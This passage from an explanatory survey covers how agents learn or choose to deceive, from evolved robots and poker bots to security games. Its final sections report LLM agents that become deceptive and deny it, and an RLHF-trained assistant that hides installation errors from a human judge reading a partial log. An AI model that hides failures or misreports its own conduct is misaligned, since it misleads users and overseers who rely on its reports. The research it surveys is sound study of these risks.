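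For a deceptive robot, the size of the error can matter even when the predicted choice is right, because the robot also has to compare what it gains by lying with what it loses. It can observe its own payoffs, but usually not its opponent's.

### Inferring payoffs from choices

Inverse game theory uses players' choices to infer what payoffs could have produced them. Ahmadi and colleagues' deceiver instead knew the payoffs and had to learn how the mark would respond.

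Suppose an observer has watched the hiding game many times. The robot hides in each area half the time, and the soldier searches each area half the time. The observer knows that the robot gets 18 when the soldier misses it and 2 when he finds it, and assumes that the two are in equilibrium. For the soldier to be willing to randomise, both searches must be worth the same to him on average:

(area 1, robot there) + (area 1, robot elsewhere) = (area 2, robot elsewhere) + (area 2, robot there),

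where each bracket is the soldier's payoff for a search. One equation cannot determine four numbers. All of these soldiers would behave identically:

| Soldier's payoff for finding the robot | For missing it | What he wants | β | Wagner and Arkin's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | to find it | −1 | deceive |
| 12 | 8 | to find it, but less | −0.47 | deceive |
| 10 | 10 | nothing in particular | 0 | do not deceive |
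| 2 | 18 | to avoid it | 1 | do not deceive |

The observations fit a soldier who is hunting the robot and one who would rather not meet it equally well, yet the rule, with the 2009 threshold of −0.33, gives opposite verdicts for the two. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, note that, in the extreme case, a payoff matrix of zeros fits any equilibrium.

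Seeing the soldier choose with different information would help, but more games of the same kind would not. If he learns for certain that the robot is in area 1 and goes there, the last row is wrong. If he does so reliably, the third row is doubtful too. The first two rows still fit, because the soldiers they describe both want to find the robot and differ only in how much.

Payments can reveal how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another. Suppose the soldier is offered 5 to search area 2 when he knows the robot is in area 1. The soldier in the second row accepts, since 8 + 5 is more than 12. The soldier in the first row refuses, since 2 + 5 is less than 18, and he would need more than 16 to accept. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) develops this idea into an algorithm that learns players' payoffs by observing how they respond to payments and signals. The players don't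 have to be in equilibrium, but they must learn well enough that, over time, they do nearly as well on average as they would have by sticking to any single action. A robot in hiding can seldom pay its pursuer, though it could leave out something valuable and see whether he stops for it.

Barbara and colleagues instead estimate the whole set of matrices that fit the observed play, and leave the choice among them until later. A cautious deceiver could then lie only if lying would benefit it under every matrix in the set. Even the set can be hard to estimate, because rare actions have a large effect on it. Suppose the robot always hides in area 2 and the soldier has searched area 2 in all 50 games. This fits any payoffs that make searching area 2 worth at least as much to him as searching area 1. But if he actually searches area 1 one time in a thousand, and is in exact equilibrium, the two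 searches must be worth exactly the same to him. An observer has a 95% chance of seeing no search of area 1 in 50 games.

Barbara and colleagues prove that because of this jump, no fixed number of observations is enough in general. The problem becomes manageable if players take each action they ever use with at least some minimum frequency, or if the observer allows for play slightly short of equilibrium. In the first case, once the observer knows which actions the players use, halving the error takes about four times as many observations.

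Real players make mistakes, so most methods also need a model of how reliably people pursue their payoffs. A common model makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(λu), where u is its payoff and λ measures how consistently the player picks the better option. When λ is 0, the player chooses at random. This model creates another ambiguity, because different combinations of payoff and λ can produce the same behavior. A soldier who gains 16 by searching the right area and has a λ of 0.1 will search there 83% of the time, and so will one who gains 4 and has a λ of 0.4. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers the players' rationality together with their payoffs.

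Results from simulated games show how much depends on the assumed model. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, generated choices in a version of Chicken from players whose preferences they knew, then tried to recover those preferences. One method assumed a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow shared signals (such as traffic lights) that none of them would gain by disobeying. Another assumed players who respond to each other's last move with some randomness, as in the formula above. The true weights on the players' preferences lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and the average errors were:

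| Observations | Correlated equilibrium | Noisy responses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.114 | 0.433 |
| 2,000 | 0.084 | 0.131 |

The equilibrium method had an advantage here because the data came from a correlated equilibrium. The other method's error tripled at 1,000 observations, where its estimate of λ jumped from 0.5 to 2. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute this to greater sensitivity to noise in the sample, though the trade-off between λ and the payoffs could also explain it.

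The advantage disappeared in simulations of drivers meeting at a junction without signals. The equilibrium methods no longer matched what the drivers did, while the noisy-response model predicted 72.6% of their actions. An observer therefore has to know whether two parties are coordinating to know which method to trust.

Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, look for payoffs under which the players could have gained little by acting differently. This potential gain is close to Vorobeychik and colleagues' ε, but Feik and colleagues use it in the opposite direction, to infer payoffs from behaviour. In a simulated market of competing firms, their payoff estimates stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data that made an established method fail.

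### Acting on an uncertain estimate

An agent rarely needs to settle all of this before it acts. Suppose it has narrowed the other party down to two possibilities. If the other is an opponent, a lie gains the agent 4. If the other is a partner, the lie costs it 6 in lost cooperation. With p as the probability of an opponent, lying is worth

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6,

compared with 0 for honesty. Lying therefore pays only if p is above 0.6. An agent that starts at 0.5 expects to lose 1 by lying, so it stays honest.

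It then sees the other party make a move that opponents make 80% of the time and partners 30%. By Bayes' rule,

p = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

Lying is now worth about 1.3, so the agent should lie. If the party then does the opposite, which opponents do 20% of the time and partners do 70% of the time, p falls to 0.43 and the agent should be honest again.

An agent can do better by observing before it decides whether to lie. If it had to decide at once, it would be honest and get 0. If it waits, it will see the suspicious move 55% of the time and then gain about 1.27 by lying, which raises its average payoff to about 0.7. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.7 to observe first.

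With predefined payoffs for a known opponent, the agent would have lied from the start. Learning prevents that mistake, but the agent's new decision to lie depends on several other numbers. If partners made the move 55% of the time instead of 30%, p would be 0.59 and the agent would stay honest. An estimate of 30% from ten encounters with partners could easily be wrong by that much, since a true rate of 55% produces three or fewer such moves in ten encounters about 10% of the time. If the loss from lying to a partner is 12 instead of 6, the threshold rises to 0.75, and a p of 0.73 is too low to justify lying. In this example, somebody still has to supply the 4 and the 6, or the agent has to learn them by telling some lies and observing the results.

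### Learning to deceive without a rule

An agent can also learn directly which signals lead to higher rewards, without using a payoff matrix. It then doesn't need to estimate what the mark wants, and nobody has to specify when it should lie.

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved simulated robots that looked for food. The food and a poison source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from close by. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for every twentieth at the poison. The researchers started with random controllers, bred from the more successful robots for 500 generations, and ran each of four treatments 20 times.

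All treatments used the same scoring, but they differed in whether the ten robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and in whether the researchers selected the best individuals or the best colonies. In three treatments, the robots evolved useful signals. For instance, when the robots were identical and the researchers selected the best colonies, most colonies lit up near the food and approached blue light, while others lit up near the poison and avoided the light.

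Deception appeared only among unrelated robots selected as individuals. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, so each gained by keeping others away. In all 20 runs, robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of those runs the others still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction began when robots were still flashing at random. More robots gathered near the food, so there was more blue light there, and approaching it helped robots find food. Later robots exploited this attraction. It weakened over the last 200 generations, but these colonies still did worse than similar ones whose lights the researchers had disabled.

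The designers had predefined the score, but it included no payoff for misleading anyone. The selection method mattered just as much because it determined whether a robot benefited from another's success, so a designer who looked only at the points for food and poison could not have predicted which colonies would lie. The deceivers were also very simple, with only 30 connections in each controller. *After 150 years of watching*, a later article on the study of animal behaviour, concludes that comparisons between species should consider how complex or flexible a deception is, since deception itself may require very little.

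A robot can also vary its deceptions without learning anything about payoffs. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, showed 60 students a simulated robot moving towards one of two targets. Over 20 rounds, the students used a sliding scale to track their guess about which target it was heading for. The robot could head for the wrong target first, zigzag between them, stay in the middle or go straight to the right one. For half the students, it chose a path at random each time. For the others, it halved the probability of the path it had just used and shared the difference among paths it had used less. If all four paths start at 25%, the one just used falls to 12.5% and the others rise to about 29% each.

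From the fifth round on, the second group made larger errors than the first. The direct path also became misleading, because students who had seen the robot feint expected it to turn. But the second group's average error stayed near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score a student would get by leaving the slider in the middle. The robot mostly kept students from learning anything and seldom convinced them of the wrong target. It also received no feedback from them. Ayub and colleagues had predefined the paths, the switching rule and the aim of being unpredictable, so the robot adapts to its own record and would behave the same with no one watching.

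Reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn the most reward, does respond to the target of the deception. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) trained two programs against each other for 100,000 games of simplified poker. One of them, a deep Q-network, learned only from the chips it won and lost, without being taught to bluff. It estimated the value of each action and usually took the one with the highest estimate.

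A poker program could learn to bluff from the results of its own hands. Suppose the pot holds 8 chips, the program has a hopeless hand, and it must put in 4 chips to raise. If the opponent folds half the time, a raise earns 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 chips on average, while folding earns 0. A simple learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. Starting from 0, the estimate rises to 0.8 after one successful bluff and falls to 0.32 if the next one fails, but over many hands it settles around 2, so the program bluffs. If the opponent starts calling 80% of the time, the average drops to −1.6 and the program stops bluffing.

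The other program used a game-theoretic method that works towards an equilibrium, in which a player has to bluff sometimes to stay unpredictable. It bluffed more often than the Q-network, but the two programs' bluffs succeeded at about the same rate.

Much stronger programs now learn hidden-information games from results alone. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) built Ataraxos to play Stratego, a board game in which neither side can see what the other's pieces are. It learned by playing against itself and then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its model of an opponent's hidden pieces also comes from those practice games, so like Wagner's robot with a stranger, it assumes that the opponent resembles itself. Ataraxos didn't need to learn what Niemeijer wanted, because one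 side's win is the other's loss, but an agent that might be facing either an opponent or a partner can't infer the other's goals this way.

The reward is predefined in these games too, as chips in one and wins, draws and losses in the other, but the designer no longer has a rule that can be read in advance. Anyone can apply Wagner and Arkin's rule to a matrix and see whether the robot will try to deceive, even if the decision is a bad one. The Q-network's tendency to bluff is spread across two layers of 256 units, and Začiragić and colleagues had to run another 100,000 games to measure it. They also had to decide what counted as a bluff. One test counted any raise with a weak hand. A stricter test compared the hand with those that the program usually raised in the same position. This gave a lower count for the same player.

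Removing the deception is also harder when there is no threshold to change. Floreano and colleagues could disable the blue lights, but that would remove honest signals too. Asking the agent whether it deceived may not work either. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes language-model agents that bid against each other and revised their strategies after each round of experience. They drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could succeed, and increasingly justified or played down what they had done. Under sustained competition, some denied having been dishonest.

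## False payoffs in security games

The methods for learning payoffs mostly treat the evidence as at worst noisy. But a party who knows an opponent is estimating payoffs may prefer to supply false evidence. Security games, in which a defender with limited resources protects several targets from an attacker, give both sides a reason to do this. A defender can make a worthless computer look valuable, and an attacker can act as if he wanted something else.

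### Publishing a false matrix

A honeypot is a decoy computer that draws attackers away from the real ones. Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, generalise this trick. Their true matrix, G, lists what the attacker takes from the defender for each pair of choices. The defender knows G, but the attacker sees only G + D, where D lists the defender's false changes to the entries. G + D is an induced matrix, like the one the hide-and-seek robot built, except that the defender can simply publish it. The sizes of the changes in any one column may add up to at most Δ, a limit both sides know.

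The defender then solves a problem with two levels:

minimise xᵀGy over x, D and y, where y must be a strategy the attacker would choose if G + D were true.

Here x and y are the probabilities with which the defender and the attacker choose their actions, and xᵀGy is the defender's average loss. At the lower level, the attacker picks the y that guarantees him the most in the announced matrix. At the upper level, the defender picks the lie and her own action to minimize her average loss in the true matrix, given this y. By assumption, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor.

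Take a defender who can guard one of two servers:

| | Attacker goes for server 1 | Attacker goes for server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guards server 1** | true 0, announced 2 | true 2, announced 0 |
| **Defender guards server 2** | true 6, announced 6 | true 0, announced 0 |

If both sides know the true payoffs, the defender guards server 1 three quarters of the time and loses 1.5 on average. In the announced matrix, server 2 looks empty and server 1 seems to yield 2 even when guarded, so attacking server 1 is the attacker's dominant action. The attacker chooses server 1, which the defender is guarding, and the defender loses nothing.

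This lie needs a Δ of 2, though a milder version works with anything above 1. With a Δ of 0.4, the defender can announce that the unguarded servers are worth 6.4 and 1.6. The attacker then attacks server 1 only 20% of the time, because he expects it to be guarded, and a defender who guards server 2 loses 1.2 on average.

Gould and Vamvoudakis tested their methods on 100 random games with five actions for each side. The defender's advantage over honest play grew with Δ. Finding the best lie soon becomes impractical as the game grows, so they also give a faster method that gains the defender less.

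### An attacker who expects the worst

Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that a cautious attacker who knows about the lie acts exactly like one who believes the announcement, so the knowledge does not help him. He treats every matrix within Δ of the announced one as possibly the true one and chooses the strategy with the best guaranteed result.

Whichever server the attacker picks, the defender may have used the whole budget Δ for that column to exaggerate his payoff against her actual choice. His guaranteed payoff is therefore the guarantee under the announced payoffs minus Δ. The same is true of every mixture of servers, so the order of his options doesn't change. In the example, server 1 guarantees 2 − 2 = 0 and server 2 guarantees 0 − 2 = −2, so he still picks server 1.

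This depends heavily on how the model limits the lie. If the limit were 4 for the whole matrix instead of 2 per column, the defender could still make the same announcement, but always attacking server 1 would guarantee the attacker only 2 − 4 = −2. Splitting attacks evenly would guarantee 1 − 2 = −1, because the defender could not have used the same 4 on both columns. A cautious attacker would therefore split his attacks evenly and gain 1 on average against a defender who guarded server 1.

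The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows nothing else about the true payoffs. If he knew that no server's payoff could be negative, he would know that server 2 guarantees at least 0, just like server 1, and he would have no reason to prefer server 1 out of caution.

Gould and Vamvoudakis conclude that no announced matrix gives the mark usable insight into the true payoffs. That is too strong for a mark who reasons about likelihoods. An attacker who asked why a defender would advertise server 1 might suspect that server 2 was worth something, much as Crawford's sophisticated Germans treated a message as evidence about its sender. The cautious attacker doesn't make this inference because he prepares for the worst lie, however unlikely it is.

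### A deceiver who assumes nothing

Gould and Vamvoudakis also consider a cautious defender, who wants the best result she can guarantee whatever the attacker does. She gains nothing from lying, because the false matrix affects her loss only by changing the attacker's choice, and she already allows for every possible choice. Her best plan is to guard server 1 three quarters of the time, which limits her average loss to 1.5.

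To gain more, she has to bet on how the attacker thinks. If she publishes the false matrix and always guards server 1, she loses nothing when he attacks server 1 and 2 when he attacks server 2. The bet improves her average result if he attacks server 1 more than a quarter of the time. That threshold is low, but she still needs some model of the attacker to believe he will exceed it.

### Acting as if you wanted something else

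An attacker can also falsify his payoffs by acting as though they were different. Researchers usually study this in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and then chooses a best response. The strategy may be random, in which case the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome. In a security game, the defender is the leader, because an attacker can watch the patrols before he strikes. Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service have used scheduling systems based on such models.

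The defender needs to know what the attacker wants. Several algorithms learn this by trying out patrols and observing his responses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can exploit these algorithms. For example, one guard might protect two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gets 3 if he succeeds at A, 1 if he succeeds at B, and nothing if he meets the guard.

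If the defender knows this, she guards A with probability c = 0.75, which makes both targets equally attractive to the attacker because 3(1 − c) = c. When the follower (here the attacker) has several best responses, the usual convention is that he picks the one the leader (the defender) prefers, since she can make him strictly prefer it by changing her strategy slightly. Under this convention, he attacks A.

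Now suppose the attacker responds to the trial patrols as if A were worth less to him. Once the defender has settled on a strategy, he has to keep acting the part:

| Value of A that he feigns | Guard at A | Target he attacks | Attacker's true average | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the truth) | 75% | A | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1.1 | 52% | A | 1.43 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 50% | A | 1.50 | −0.50 |
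| 0.5 | 33% | B | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The first and third rows come from Gan and colleagues' example, and the others follow from the same calculation. Feigning indifference between the targets doubles the attacker's payoff. Feigning a preference for B works less well, because he then has to attack B to keep up the pretence.

With a feigned value of 1, the game looks zero-sum to the defender, which leads her to play her maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. Here that is the even split. Gan and colleagues prove that, in their security games, an attacker who can feign any payoffs does best by leading the defender to this strategy. She could have worked it out from her own payoffs alone, so learning from this attacker leaves her where she would have been if she had never tried. The proof leaves out whatever the attacker gives up during the learning period, on the assumption that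 the period is short compared with what follows.

### How far a follower can push

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to all Stackelberg games with finitely many actions. It proves that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin payoff. He can also compute the false payoffs efficiently.

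One of their matrices can describe an employer and a worker who together produce a profit of 1. The employer commits to keeping the profit with some probability and giving it to the worker otherwise. The worker can stay, or leave for an outside offer worth α to him, in which case the employer gets nothing. If α is 0.1, an employer who knows this keeps the profit 90% of the time, which gives the worker just enough to stay. But if he acts throughout the learning period as if his outside offer were worth 0.99, the employer learns to keep the profit 1% of the time. His average payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.99, and the employer's falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The theorem doesn't protect the employer from this loss, because her guaranteed payoff is 0.

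A follower who feigns a preference can benefit the leader as well as himself. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings each party −1 and mutual defection −2. The follower gets 0 by defecting on a cooperator, so a leader who knows his payoffs expects him to defect whatever she does, and she defects too. If he convinces her that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to him, she can safely commit to cooperating. He has to cooperate as well to keep up the act, and both get −1 instead of −2.

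### Making the act expensive

An attacker who feigns indifference between A and B is vulnerable because he has to act consistently with that pretense. Suppose the defender, believing that the attacker values both targets equally, guards A half the time but B only 49% of the time. A truly indifferent attacker would choose B, so the impostor must too. He gets 0.51 instead of the 1.5 he would get from attacking A, which is also less than the 0.75 he would have got by being honest.

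The defender can't apply this adjustment to every attacker. If she also took one point of protection from B after learning the true value of 3, the attacker would expect 0.75 from A and 0.76 from B. He would switch to B, and her average loss would jump from 0.25 to 0.76. She needs a policy, a rule set in advance for how she will respond to each set of payoffs she might learn. Here, she could guard A 75% of the time against an attacker who seems to value it at 3, and use the 50–49 split against one who seems indifferent. Against an attacker who really is indifferent, this raises her average loss only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51.

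But that policy works only if there are no other kinds of attacker. If a value of 1.1 is also possible, the impostor can feign that and get 1.43, unless the policy covers it too. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy in security games when the defender has a finite list of possible attackers. For each attacker on the list, they calculate what share the defender gets of what she would have had if that attacker had been honest, and they score the policy by the lowest share. For an unlimited or unknown range of attackers, their rule of thumb is for the defender to make the attacker's choice among his equally good targets partly random. This makes no difference to an honest attacker, but an impostor can no longer count on getting the target he secretly prefers.

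In their simulations, a defender who ignored manipulation lost very little when they drew the list of attackers at random. When they always included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to hers, the other attackers had an ideal one to imitate. She then did much worse than she would have with the best policy, which sometimes recovered nearly everything she would have got from honest attackers.

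*Imitative Follower Deception* covers Stackelberg games in general and assumes that the leader knows how common each type of follower is. In its main example, a ranger faces one of two equally likely types of poacher. The best single patrol for both types gives her an average payoff of 0. A policy that responds differently to each type, with a small adjustment to deter imitation, gives her 0.2475. Outside security games, even approximating the best policy is computationally hard when there are many types. Gan, Xu and colleagues found that the problem becomes manageable if the leader may randomise over her responses and uses only policies under which no type gains by lying.

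All of these policies except the rule of thumb require the leader to list the follower's possible payoffs before she starts learning. The follower also has to know her policy well enough for it to deter him. Birmpas and colleagues leave open how to find the best policy against a follower who can feign any payoffs.

### Limits on the lie

A follower's deception does less damage when his own losses from it limit how far he can take it. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a leader and a follower who both contribute to meeting a demand whose size only the follower knows. With one choice of the model's constants, a leader who knew the demand would supply a fifth of it and get the follower to supply two fifths. The follower would like her to believe that the demand is five times its true size, because she would then supply all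 of the true demand. To raise her estimate, he has to supply more than he would like now, in the hope of supplying less later.

Güçlü and colleagues cap the total cost of these departures over T rounds at a budget C. Up to constant factors, the leader's unavoidable extra loss, compared with knowing the demand from the start, grows like the larger of log T and C, but no faster than T. A simple learning rule of theirs achieves this rate, so the bound is about as tight as it can be. Without manipulation, the leader's extra loss per round shrinks towards zero as she learns. If the follower's budget grows in proportion to T, this loss per round never disappears, whatever learning rule she uses.

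They also give an example in which a little manipulation helps the leader, because the follower's distortion partly cancels a bias in her learning rule. A larger manipulation budget starts to hurt her.

Other results on learning from strategic opponents seem to conflict. In a well-known result about pricing, a seller who faces the same patient buyer in every round can't do better by learning from his purchases than by always charging the best fixed price, because the buyer will refuse some good offers to keep the price down. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) proves that pricing is unusual. In random Stackelberg games, the chance that a leader gains by learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, even if the follower plans ahead as well as she does. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and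 colleagues, 2024) proves that in some games an uninformed player facing a fully informed and equally rational opponent cannot reach, by learning, the payoff she would get if she knew everything and committed to her best strategy, because her opponent would change his behaviour if she used what she learned against him.

Both findings can be true because they compare the learner with different standards. Albert and colleagues ask whether she does better than with a fixed strategy, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether she does as well as with full information. A defender may gain from studying an attacker and still do worse than if she had known him from the start.

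The leader can also mislead a follower who is learning. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower estimates how good each of his actions is from past rewards. The leader first plays so that one action gives him high rewards, then switches to a strategy under which that action is good for her but no longer best for him. This resembles the deception bonus against a mark who counts past moves, except that the follower learns from his own rewards. Those rewards are real and mislead him only about future ones. The paper proves that this deception benefits the leader in a defined class of games, not in all games.

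### Judges who see only part of the work

In the security games, someone tries to corrupt the payoff estimate, but payoffs learned from human judgement can also be wrong without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, an algorithm infers a reward from their choices, and the system trains to maximise that reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when those people see only part of the behaviour and have to guess the rest.

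The main example is an AI assistant that installs software while a person judges its work from a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log is empty, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose that an installation works half the time and that hiding a failure is worse for the user than reporting it. The following payoffs are illustrative. The last column assumes that the judge, on seeing an empty log, puts a 25% probability on a hidden failure:

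| The assistant | If it would work | If it would fail | True average | Average as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skips the installation** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Installs and reports errors** | 6 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Installs and hides errors** | 6 | −4 | 1 | 2.5 |

This judge values an empty log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1 and a visible error at −2, so training favours hiding errors, even though honest reports would be better for the user. A judge who put the probability of a hidden error above 50% would prefer the honest assistant. Lang and colleagues ran simulations with their own payoffs and found that the system switched from hiding errors to reporting them at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

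They call this deceptive inflation. A system's behaviour qualifies if, compared with some alternative, it makes the judge overestimate results by more on average and also looks better to the judge. Here the judge overestimates the result by 3 when a failure is hidden, or by 1.5 on average, and never overestimates the honest assistant's results. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

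The opposite fault, overjustification, occurs when a system corrects the judge's underestimates in a way that serves the user worse. For example, a second assistant produces long logs that the user doesn't want, because the judge would otherwise doubt that a quiet installation had worked.

Lang and colleagues' theorem assumes that what the judge sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness. It compares a behaviour that is best in the judge's eyes but not in fact with one that is best in fact but not in the judge's eyes. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It looks better than the second but is worse, so the judge must be overestimating it by more, underestimating it by less, or both.

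The theorem does not apply if the behaviour the judge rates best is also truly the best. This happens if the judge sees everything, or if the judge knows exactly how the system behaves and draws perfect inferences. In the second case, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, a judge who knew that the assistant always hid errors would read an empty log as a failure and value the hiding assistant at its true average of 1.

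A more practical remedy is to give the learning algorithm a description of what the judges can see and what they believe about the rest. The algorithm can then look for the true payoffs that would have led such judges to make these choices. Sometimes only one set of payoffs fits, apart from a constant added to every outcome, and small errors in the description of the judges' beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred payoffs.

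In other cases, many sets of payoffs fit the same choices, as they did when an observer tried to infer the soldier's payoffs from his searches. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the judge values such a log at 6 and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant suppressed errors. The judge's choices fit a user who values both kinds of success at 6. They fit equally well a user who values ordinary success at 5 and success with suppression at 15, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. An algorithm that chose the second set of payoffs would train the assistant to hide errors, even if its model of the judge were perfect.

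Lang and colleagues tested the remedy in four small simulations where ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour. It succeeded in three, though they attribute one of those successes, where several answers fitted, to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors. They also suggest showing the judges everything in some cases, which would be more expensive, or letting them question the system about what they couldn't see.

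A designer who sets the payoff for a hidden failure at −4 may guess badly, but no log can change that number. Learning the payoffs from judges removes the need to guess, but it lets anyone who controls what the judges see influence the payoffs. In this example, the assistant can do so because it controls the log.
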